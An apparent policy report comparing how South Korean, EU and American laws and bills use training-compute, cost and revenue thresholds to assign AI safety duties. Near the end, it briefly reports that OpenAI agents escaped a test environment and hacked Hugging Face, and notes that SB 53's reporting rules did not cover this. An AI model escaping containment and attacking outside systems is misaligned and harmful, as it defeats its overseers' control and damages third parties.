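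In January 2026 the government still believed that no existing model met the criteria. This later claim is a little easier to defend, because the decree by then had two further conditions, and a model above the 10^26 compute threshold might have failed one of them. But Grok 4 seems clearly to have used state-of-the-art technology. If the ministry held to its view, the safety duties applied to no one when they took effect.

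ITIF wants the National Assembly to remove the compute threshold from Article 32, because compute measures the resources that went into a model and not the effects of using it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models could miss a powerful vision model. ITIF would instead have Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after release and track their failures. Such testing could reveal problems that a compute figure would not predict, but only once people were already using the system, and the institute would still need a way to decide which systems to test first.

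Park objects more specifically that a threshold for training compute leaves out the computation a model performs while answering a request. Newer models that reason at length or act as agents owe much of their ability to this computation. The same criticism applies to the thresholds in the EU and the American states. The decree's extra conditions do not solve the problem, because they cannot bring in a model trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold. In May 2026 the ministry proposed amendments to the decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) presents them as measures to strengthen the AI industry. There is no known change to the 10^26 figure.

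### Revenue and users: the domestic representative

The Korean law does use monetary thresholds, but for a different duty. Article 36 requires certain foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in Korea. It applies only to companies with no address or office in the country. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives the final thresholds. A foreign company needs a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

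- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying one of the ministry's corrective or suspension orders

The ministry changed the last condition as it revised the decree. According to ITIF, an order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident was enough to meet it in the September draft. The November draft referred instead to a request for data after an incident. The final version requires a fine, so hardly any company can meet the condition during the grace period.

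The total-revenue figure includes all of a company's sales worldwide. For a company that sells little besides AI, the 10-billion-won condition matters more because it is a hundred times lower. A developer with $7 million in AI revenue would need a representative even if its total sales were far below $662 million.

The representative gives the government a contact in Korea. CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), says the representative deals with the government on the company's behalf. Shin & Kim list the tasks as submitting the safety results for high-performance AI, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the required measures if it is.

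Korean law thus uses compute to help identify systems that may be dangerous enough to need safety measures. It uses revenue and user numbers to identify foreign companies that do enough business, or have enough Korean users, for the ministry to need a local contact. A foreign startup with no revenue and few users could train a system that meets all three conditions for high-performance AI, and it would then have the safety duties but would not need a representative. A foreign software company with $2 billion in sales and one modest AI product in Korea would need a representative but would have no duties under Article 32. A Korean developer that trains a system with more than 10^26 operations could have the safety duties but would never need a representative, because the ministry can already contact it in Korea.

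This arrangement has a weakness in the startup's case, because the ministry would have to enforce the safety duties against a company with no presence in Korea and no local contact. Such cases should be rare while training runs of this size are so expensive, because a company that can pay for one will usually also have revenue or users.

The monetary thresholds come from Korean law. The ministry said in September 2025 that they were in line with the country's network and personal information laws, which also require some foreign companies to appoint representatives. According to Jeon, the new element is the test for AI-service revenue. Korean officials were already familiar with revenue thresholds and wrote them into the same decree as the compute threshold, but did not use them to decide who has safety duties. It is therefore unlikely that Korea used compute for those duties simply because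 its laws did not usually classify companies by revenue.

ITIF objects to these thresholds too, arguing that risk should trigger oversight regardless of a company's size or home country. Article 36 doesn't set different safety standards for foreign companies, which weakens the objection. Its main effect is to ensure that they, like domestic companies, have an address in Korea and someone there to answer the ministry's questions. But appointing a representative costs money, and a company may have to do so even if its AI products pose little risk.

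### How many other countries use compute

Outside the United States, only the EU's and South Korea's AI laws are known to contain a compute threshold, and only South Korea's is a national law. The two are not independent examples, because South Korea modeled its Act on the EU's and took its threshold number from the United States. They do not show that most national AI laws use a compute threshold.

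The table covers the most obvious countries to compare. The entries for countries other than Korea draw mainly on Park's survey from early 2026.

| Country | Law or proposal | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and decree, in force since January 2026 | The Act leaves the number to the decree, which sets 10^26 |
| Italy | National AI law, in force since October 2025, alongside the EU AI Act | 10^25, from the EU Act |
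| Japan | 2025 act promoting AI research and use | None known; the act relies on guidance instead of penalties |
| United Kingdom | 2023 policy paper; no general AI statute | None |
| China | Separate rules for particular kinds of AI service; no general AI law | None known in the binding rules |
| Brazil | Bill 2338, passed by the Senate and under review in the lower house | Not established; not yet law |
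| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Not established |
| Kazakhstan and Taiwan | National AI legislation | Not established |

Several of these governments have little use for a compute threshold because they do not regulate models themselves. The British policy paper proposed regulating what AI does in particular applications rather than assigning rules to whole technologies. India's guidelines of November 2025 likewise leave AI to the regulators of each sector instead of regulating the underlying technology. Under such a system, a hospital's diagnostic tool is subject to medical rules whether its training took 10^22 or 10^26 operations.

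Japan's act aims to promote AI and relies on government guidance and cooperation with companies, so it imposes no heavy duties that a threshold would need to limit to the largest developers. Italy has its own AI law, but as an EU member it is already subject to the 10^25 presumption, so counting it separately would count the EU's rule twice.

The Vietnamese, Kazakh and Taiwanese laws are most likely to change the count. Checking them requires looking beyond the statutes, because a legislature can leave the number to a later decree or to a regulator. The Korean Act, for example, refers to computation but gives no figure. Brazil's bill could add another example if it becomes law with a compute threshold, but it is not yet evidence of how countries regulate.

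China's binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labeling of AI-generated content. Whether they apply depends on what a service does. In March 2024, however, a group of scholars led by Zhang Linghan published a draft of a general AI law that lists compute among its criteria for "critical AI". The draft has no official status, and Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

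## American laws and bills: from compute alone to compute plus money

South Korea's figure of 10^26 operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order had no cost or revenue threshold. State legislators and then members of Congress introduced such thresholds over the next three years, as they wrote bills with heavier duties.

### Executive Order 14110

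The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general models powerful enough to pose serious security risks (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial testing. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

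The Department of Commerce was supposed to decide which models and computers were covered and to update its criteria regularly. Until it did, the order required reports on:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center, with very fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second

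Unlike the other two thresholds, the cluster threshold is a speed. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Its owner had to report it even before training anything on it.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a fairly small model trained on DNA could help someone design a pathogen. None of the state laws kept it. California, New York and Illinois regulate only foundation models, which they define as models trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA falls outside that definition, however much compute its training used.

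Section 4.2, which set these thresholds, required companies above them to send information to the government, but not to change a model or delay its release. Reporting costs little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations, which may be why the drafters did not exempt smaller companies.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His Executive Order 14409, from 2026, also has a category of "covered frontier models", but participation is voluntary. Companies may submit these models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

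### SB 1047 adds a price

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Its compute threshold mirrored the one in the order (Foley & Lardner, 2024), but the bill also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million.

The bill's text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to reasonably estimate what the computation would cost at average cloud prices when training began, regardless of what it had actually paid. A company using its own chips, or renting them at a discount, would therefore have applied the same price as everyone else.

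Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The bill would have covered a model trained at that cost. At $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

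A second test covered companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This cost condition was much easier to meet than the first test's. That many operations cost about $42 million at $2 an hour and about $21 million at $1 an hour, so the condition would have made no difference until prices fell much further.

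From 2027, a state agency could have replaced the compute figures, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. This would have limited the agency's power to respond to cheaper training. If it had lowered the main compute threshold to 10^25, for example, a model that cost $60 million to train would still have been exempt. The $100 million figure would also have risen with inflation while the price of computation fell, so the cost test would have excluded larger and larger training runs.

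SB 1047 set the same duties for all developers of covered models. Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 they would have needed a yearly independent audit. A startup with no sales would have had the same duties as the largest technology company if both had trained a model above the two thresholds.

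### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

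In the message, Newsom also criticized the bill for ignoring how people use a model. SB 1047's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so the bill could impose strict standards on a large model performing very basic functions. Newsom agreed that California should regulate AI before a catastrophe and accepted that it might have to do so without Congress, but he wanted a law based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

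These objections apply to compute as much as to training cost, and also to revenue, which reveals even less about what a model can do. The veto message does not suggest replacing the training-cost test with a revenue test. Yet on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. SB 53's lighter duties, which make a crude threshold less harmful, probably explain this better than a change of mind about thresholds. The law mainly requires companies to publish information, report incidents and follow their own safety plans, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

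SB 53 only partly addresses the concern about smaller models. In its opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law. The legislature did not restore the low threshold for biological models from Biden's order, which addressed one kind of small, specialized model.

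### The two tiers of SB 53

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) imposes some duties on every frontier developer and additional duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

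| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
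| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make no such statements about following the framework |
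| Employees who report dangers | Do not retaliate; inform employees of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The basic report on a new model requires little work. A developer has to state what the model is for and how to contact the company, but does not have to test whether the model is dangerous. Only large frontier developers have to publish information about their risk assessments. A startup that trains one of the world's most capable models could therefore comply without publishing anything about whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

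The penalties differ even more. The act lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller developer that fails to publish its report or disclose an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Its employees can sue if it retaliates against them for raising safety concerns, but the act provides no comparable remedy for the other duties. CSIS mistakenly describes SB 53 as covering only companies above the revenue threshold, though this is close to accurate for penalties.

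This makes California's law differ from Europe's more than their shared use of compute suggests. In the EU, a company with no revenue that trains a systemic-risk model must meet all the stricter duties and can be fined. In California, the same company would have to describe its model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face the act's civil penalty.

Revenue from any business counts toward the $500 million, including revenue from affiliates. A retailer with $10 billion in sales could not avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no customers, because it would still control the subsidiary. An independent laboratory with the same staff, computers and model would remain in the lower tier.

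The act describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is an imperfect measure of resources. A laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors before it sells anything, while an older company with $600 million in sales might have little to spare for AI safety. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

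### New York and Illinois adopt the same test

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with its original $100 million test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, after securing agreement on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

New York's law no longer includes a training-cost test, though some law-firm summaries still attribute one to it. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, replaced the entire article that the original act had added to state law. Section 1420 of the new article uses California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and sets no minimum training cost. The amendments became law in March 2026.

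New York's new text copies much of California's wording. SB 53 opens with the declaration that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's version includes the same declaration about New York. But New York's legislature adopted the revenue threshold without California's reason for it, a finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This omission suggests that the legislature's main aim was to match California.

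New York changed some of the duties. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large frontier developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contribute to the cost of administering the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only large frontier developers are liable. The amended text requires only large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, although the Future of Privacy Forum says all frontier developers must.

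Like SB 1047, the original RAISE Act used a $100 million figure and would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut both maximum penalties by 90 percent. In both California and New York, legislators adopted the revenue test along with lighter duties, so it is difficult to tell whether they thought revenue was a better test than training cost or accepted it as part of a compromise about the whole law.

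Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law keeps the same two figures, but the revenue threshold matters more because large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in an American state AI law. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million becomes subject to both the audit and safety framework requirements.

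Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That seems right about what companies must do, but it does not show that three legislatures independently preferred a revenue test, since two of them followed California.

### The federal bills of 2026

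Members of Congress kept the 10^26 figure but tried different ways of adding a financial threshold. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so its thresholds could have displaced those of California, New York and Illinois.

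The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer would need more than $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could therefore train a leading model without having any of a frontier developer's duties.

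The sponsors changed this in the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier developer by compute alone. They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors' copy prints the threshold as 10 × 26, which would mean 260 operations, but they clearly intended 10^26.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's requirements as tiered by the size of the developer. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, size means both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months, including affiliates:

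- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A federally licensed organization must also assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

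The $50 million figure means different things in the two federal texts. In the June draft, it is revenue from a single year and determines whether a company is a frontier developer. In the July bill, it is revenue over three years, an average of about $17 million a year, and helps determine whether a company has the heavier duties. Most companies that can spend $1 billion on AI in three years will probably pass such a low revenue test, so spending will usually determine which companies are in the large tier.

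The four hypothetical developers below have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Developer | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory: no revenue, $3 billion spent on AI over three years | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Startup: $25 million in revenue a year, $2 billion spent on AI over three years | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
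| Software company: $2 billion in revenue a year, $600 million spent on AI over three years | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Technology giant: $100 billion in revenue a year, $60 billion spent on AI over three years | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

The state laws put the heavier duties on the software company because it sells more, although it spends less than a third as much on AI as the startup. July's FRONTIER Act would put those duties on the startup instead. If lawmakers want the companies doing the most AI development to take the most precautions, the bill's test fits that aim better.

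Because the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, a research laboratory that sells nothing stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $20 billion. Congress could close this gap by removing the revenue condition, since a $1 billion threshold for AI spending is enough to exclude small companies.

Other federal proposals have not followed California's pattern. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, according to King & Spalding, defines a frontier model by what it can do, without a fixed compute threshold, and would give the federal government access to such models for testing. This approach is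 closer to what Newsom asked for in 2024, but someone would have to evaluate a model before knowing whether the law covered it.

Within about a year, members of Congress have proposed bills with triggers based on compute, revenue, total AI spending and capability. This variety weakens the idea that Americans consistently prefer to regulate companies by their finances. It is unconfirmed whether the December revision of the FRONTIER Act keeps the July thresholds, and which triggers the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act use.

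## What a regulator can know about compute, cost and revenue, and when

A trigger is useful only if officials can find out which models or companies meet it, preferably before a dangerous model is on the market. In 2024, Heim and Koessler listed six features that make training compute a suitable trigger: it is related to risk, easy to measure, hard to reduce without weakening the model, available before training and release, open to outside checks, and related to cost. Newer evidence has weakened the case for the link to risk more than the case for the practical advantages.

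The table compares compute with the two monetary measures.

| Question | Training compute | Training cost | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer estimate it before training? | Yes, from the planned model and data or from the chips it has reserved | Yes, if it assumes a price for computing | Last year's figure already exists, but has nothing to do with the planned model |
| Who holds the records? | The developer; a cloud company has some of them | The developer and its suppliers | The developer, its auditors and the tax authorities |
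| Can an outsider check it? | Partly, with help from the cloud company | Fairly well for rented chips, poorly for owned ones | Usually, from audited accounts |
| Does it mean the same in every country? | Almost | No, because computing prices and exchange rates differ | Mostly, apart from exchange rates and accounting rules |
| Does it follow capability? | Loosely | More loosely, because prices also change | Hardly at all |

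### Two ways to calculate compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute, and a provider may choose either. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilization, the average share of the peak speed that the chips reach.

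The architecture method starts from the design of the model. The developer works out how many operations the model needs to process one piece of data and learn from it, then multiplies by the number of times this happens. For many language models, the result is close to the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's prediction. The other four calculate how to adjust the parameter. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the developer should count only those, or the estimate will be too high.

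Suppose a developer plans to run 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40 percent of it, or 4 × 10^14. The hardware method then gives a total of about 10^26 operations. If the developer is training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 1.02 × 10^26. If a regulator has both estimates and finds a large gap between them, the developer might have left out later fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic data, which the EU also counts.

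The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider could estimate in good faith that a model used 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. Such errors matter only for models close to the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions.

The guidelines also contain calculations for eight small models, which illustrate why the number of parameters would be a poor substitute for compute. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has 600 million parameters but took more operations, about 1.3 × 10^23, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as much data.

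### Who can check the figure

The developer has the records for both methods. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also knows their number and type and how long they were rented, which is enough to calculate the most computation they could have performed. Heim and Koessler see this as an advantage of measuring compute over testing capability, which may require access to confidential details of the model.

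Rental records allow only a rough check on the compute a developer reports, because the developer may use the same chips to train one model, experiment with another and answer users' requests, and it may rent from several cloud companies. The records could expose a developer that reported a tenth of its real total, but they could not confirm a figure to within a few percent. If the developer owns its data centers, there may be no outside company with such records.

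People without access to records must estimate a model's training compute from clues such as its speed, price or reported hardware, and their estimates can be far off. Using Epoch AI data, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. CSIS also used Epoch AI's estimates but counted only about 18 in May 2026. The number of models ever trained above 10^25 FLOP cannot have fallen, so either the estimates changed or the two counts followed different rules.

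Compute is easy to compare between countries. A training run of 10^26 operations is the same size in the EU, South Korea and California, whatever the local price of electricity. The rules for counting operations complicate this slightly. The Commission counts every operation equally, although chips can perform operations on short, less precise numbers much faster than on long ones. The EU Act counts only floating-point operations, whereas Executive Order 14110 also counted operations on whole numbers. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to count operations of any type, in case developers switch to a different kind of arithmetic.

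### One training run on both sides of $100 million

Training cost depends on every number in the hardware formula and on the price of a chip-hour. In the SB 1047 example, a run of 10^26 operations took about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at an illustrative $2 an hour and $69 million at $1. A $100 million threshold would cover this run only at prices above $1.44 an hour, even though the model would be the same at any price.

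The cost of a training run depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, as well as on the price of the chips. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Their estimate implies that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 72 percent of its peak speed. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples. At 50 percent and the same rental price, the run would cost about $101 million. A regulator using a $100 million threshold would therefore need to know the developer's utilization as well as what it paid for the chips.

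A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, so the cost of a training run depends on how much of the chips' purchase price is assigned to it, and the chips will be used for several years. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and the building, and is in constant use. If the developer spreads that price over three years, each chip-hour costs $1.52 and the run costs about $106 million. Over five years, the figures fall to 91 cents and about $63 million. These figures are also illustrative and leave out electricity, which the developer would have to allocate too. An accountant could defend either period, so a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the longer one.

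SB 1047 avoided this problem by applying average cloud prices to everyone. But someone would still have had to establish the average, which is difficult when large customers negotiate private discounts. The rule also made cost little more than compute multiplied by a market price, so it gave the regulator hardly any further information about the developer. Its main effect was to let the threshold move as prices changed.

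Heim and Koessler point out that larger runs cost more, so a compute threshold already exempts most startups and academic groups. This makes a separate cost test look less necessary. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10^26 about ten times as much. But this protection weakens as chips improve. They cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million by 2031, and many more companies could afford it.

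A fixed cost threshold would drift in the opposite direction. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy ten times as many by 2031. Which drift is worse depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do in absolute terms or mainly from its being more capable than other models. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after the price of training falls, although society may have better defenses by then.

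### Revenue is easy to check but arrives late

Companies already record their revenue for tax authorities, lenders and investors. Independent auditors check many of these accounts, and customers' payments create a second set of records. An official can establish that a company's revenue exceeded $500 million last year without understanding machine learning. A private company may not publish its accounts, but it can give them to a regulator on request.

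Revenue can be disputed when a company is near the threshold. Exchange rates can move a company across it. A European developer with €450 million in sales has $450 million in revenue if a euro is worth $1, and $540 million if it is worth $1.20. Accounting rules also matter, since a developer that sells through a cloud platform may have to record either the customer's whole payment or only the share it keeps. Officials must also identify the company's affiliates. There are established methods for settling these questions, but not for working out how much a training run cost on chips the developer owned.

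Revenue does not help officials decide which of a company's models deserves attention. A developer with ten models has one revenue figure for all of them, and much of that revenue may have nothing to do with AI.

A revenue threshold can also apply too late. Suppose a laboratory with no sales trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, releases it in January 2027 and takes in $800 million that year. California looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, so the laboratory would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The heavier duties would not apply during the model's first year on the market, when people would know least about its dangers. An estimate of compute would have identified the model before training started.

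A developer's past revenue is more useful for judging what it can afford. If a duty requires an audit or a team of safety specialists, legislators have good reason to ask whether the company can pay for it. That justifies using revenue to decide how much to require of a developer, but not whether its model might be dangerous, and the state laws largely follow this division.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

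The most serious objections to compute concern how well it tracks risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is imperfectly related to prediction errors, prediction errors to capabilities, and capabilities to risk. Larger models have performed worse on some tasks, at least for a time. Capabilities can appear suddenly even when prediction errors fall smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

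In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute is an unreliable guide to risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she objected that compute thresholds do not reflect the many improvements that raise a model's performance dramatically without adding to its training FLOP.

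Better algorithms, distillation and training after the main run can each improve a model without a matching rise in its training compute, which supports her argument. Using more computation when a finished model works on a hard question can do the same. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos also quote, added that a threshold encourages companies to design models that fall just below it without making them less dangerous.

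Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant problems but misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds, which they recommend only as an initial filter. They compare this filter to American environmental rules, under which regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. Many false alarms are acceptable if the next step takes little effort, but missed models are a bigger problem because nobody examines a model that the filter has excluded.

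Heim and Koessler also doubted that developers could easily evade a compute threshold. With the same algorithms, a developer that cuts its training compute gets a weaker model, whereas it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but they regarded this as gradual progress, not evasion. They expected improvements after pre-training to have limited effect on the ranking of models. A model might improve considerably, but it would probably not overtake models from several generations later, which could use the same techniques.

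Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds but accept more of the criticism. They conclude that fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and heavy computation during use may each give a developer a more capable model than its official training compute suggests. They propose changing what regulators count, for example by including substantial fine-tuning and adjusting the total when a developer has saved computation by building on an earlier model.

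The Commission's guidelines, issued later in 2025, do part of this, but for distillation they exclude the compute used to train the parent model, where Pistillo and Villalobos wanted an adjustment. Computation during use is harder to include in any training threshold. The developer cannot state a single figure before release, because one user may ask for a quick answer and another may let the same model work on a problem for hours.

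In explaining the 10^23 line for general-purpose models, the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but says it is the most suitable basis at present. It promises to keep looking for other criteria that are fairly easy to assess, especially for smaller companies. So the Commission disagrees with Hooker mostly about whether anything better is available.

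### How the argument looks in December 2026

The strongest new evidence for Hooker's view comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish announced on December 4 that most Claude models released this year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took far less. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress.

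Most of these Claude models would therefore fall below the threshold in South Korea and in all three American state laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes Anthropic's clarification that the low figures include training after the main run. A reply to the post notes that McCandlish spoke only of most models, so the company's largest ones may still exceed 10^26. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the state laws, but its duties to report on new frontier models would not cover the smaller ones.

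This is hard to reconcile with what Heim and Koessler expected. In 2024 they placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, leading models would now take roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 operations. Some developers may be in that range, but if others can reach the frontier with a fraction of the computation, a single compute figure is not a very good way to sort models from different developers. Heim and Koessler could fairly answer that Anthropic did not evade anything, but a dangerous model below the threshold is a problem for a regulator whether the developer evaded the rule or trained the model more efficiently.

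The announcement also shows how little outsiders knew. Only days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models take about 10^27 operations, so a threshold a hundred times lower would burden developers of much weaker systems. His figure may be right for the largest models, but it is at least ten times too high for most of this year's Claude models. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would have a downside. Legislators who choose a threshold without access to developers' records are partly guessing which models it will cover.

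In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold alone. However, SB 53 requires reports only of certain kinds of incident, so a lower compute threshold might not have brought the hack within the law.

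Anthropic still wants regulators to use compute. IT之家 reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June, and that McCandlish considers compute an important foundation of AI development. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Much of the new evidence shows that a threshold of 10^26 is too high, but it does not show that compute is useless. The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these Claude models that took more than 10^25 operations.

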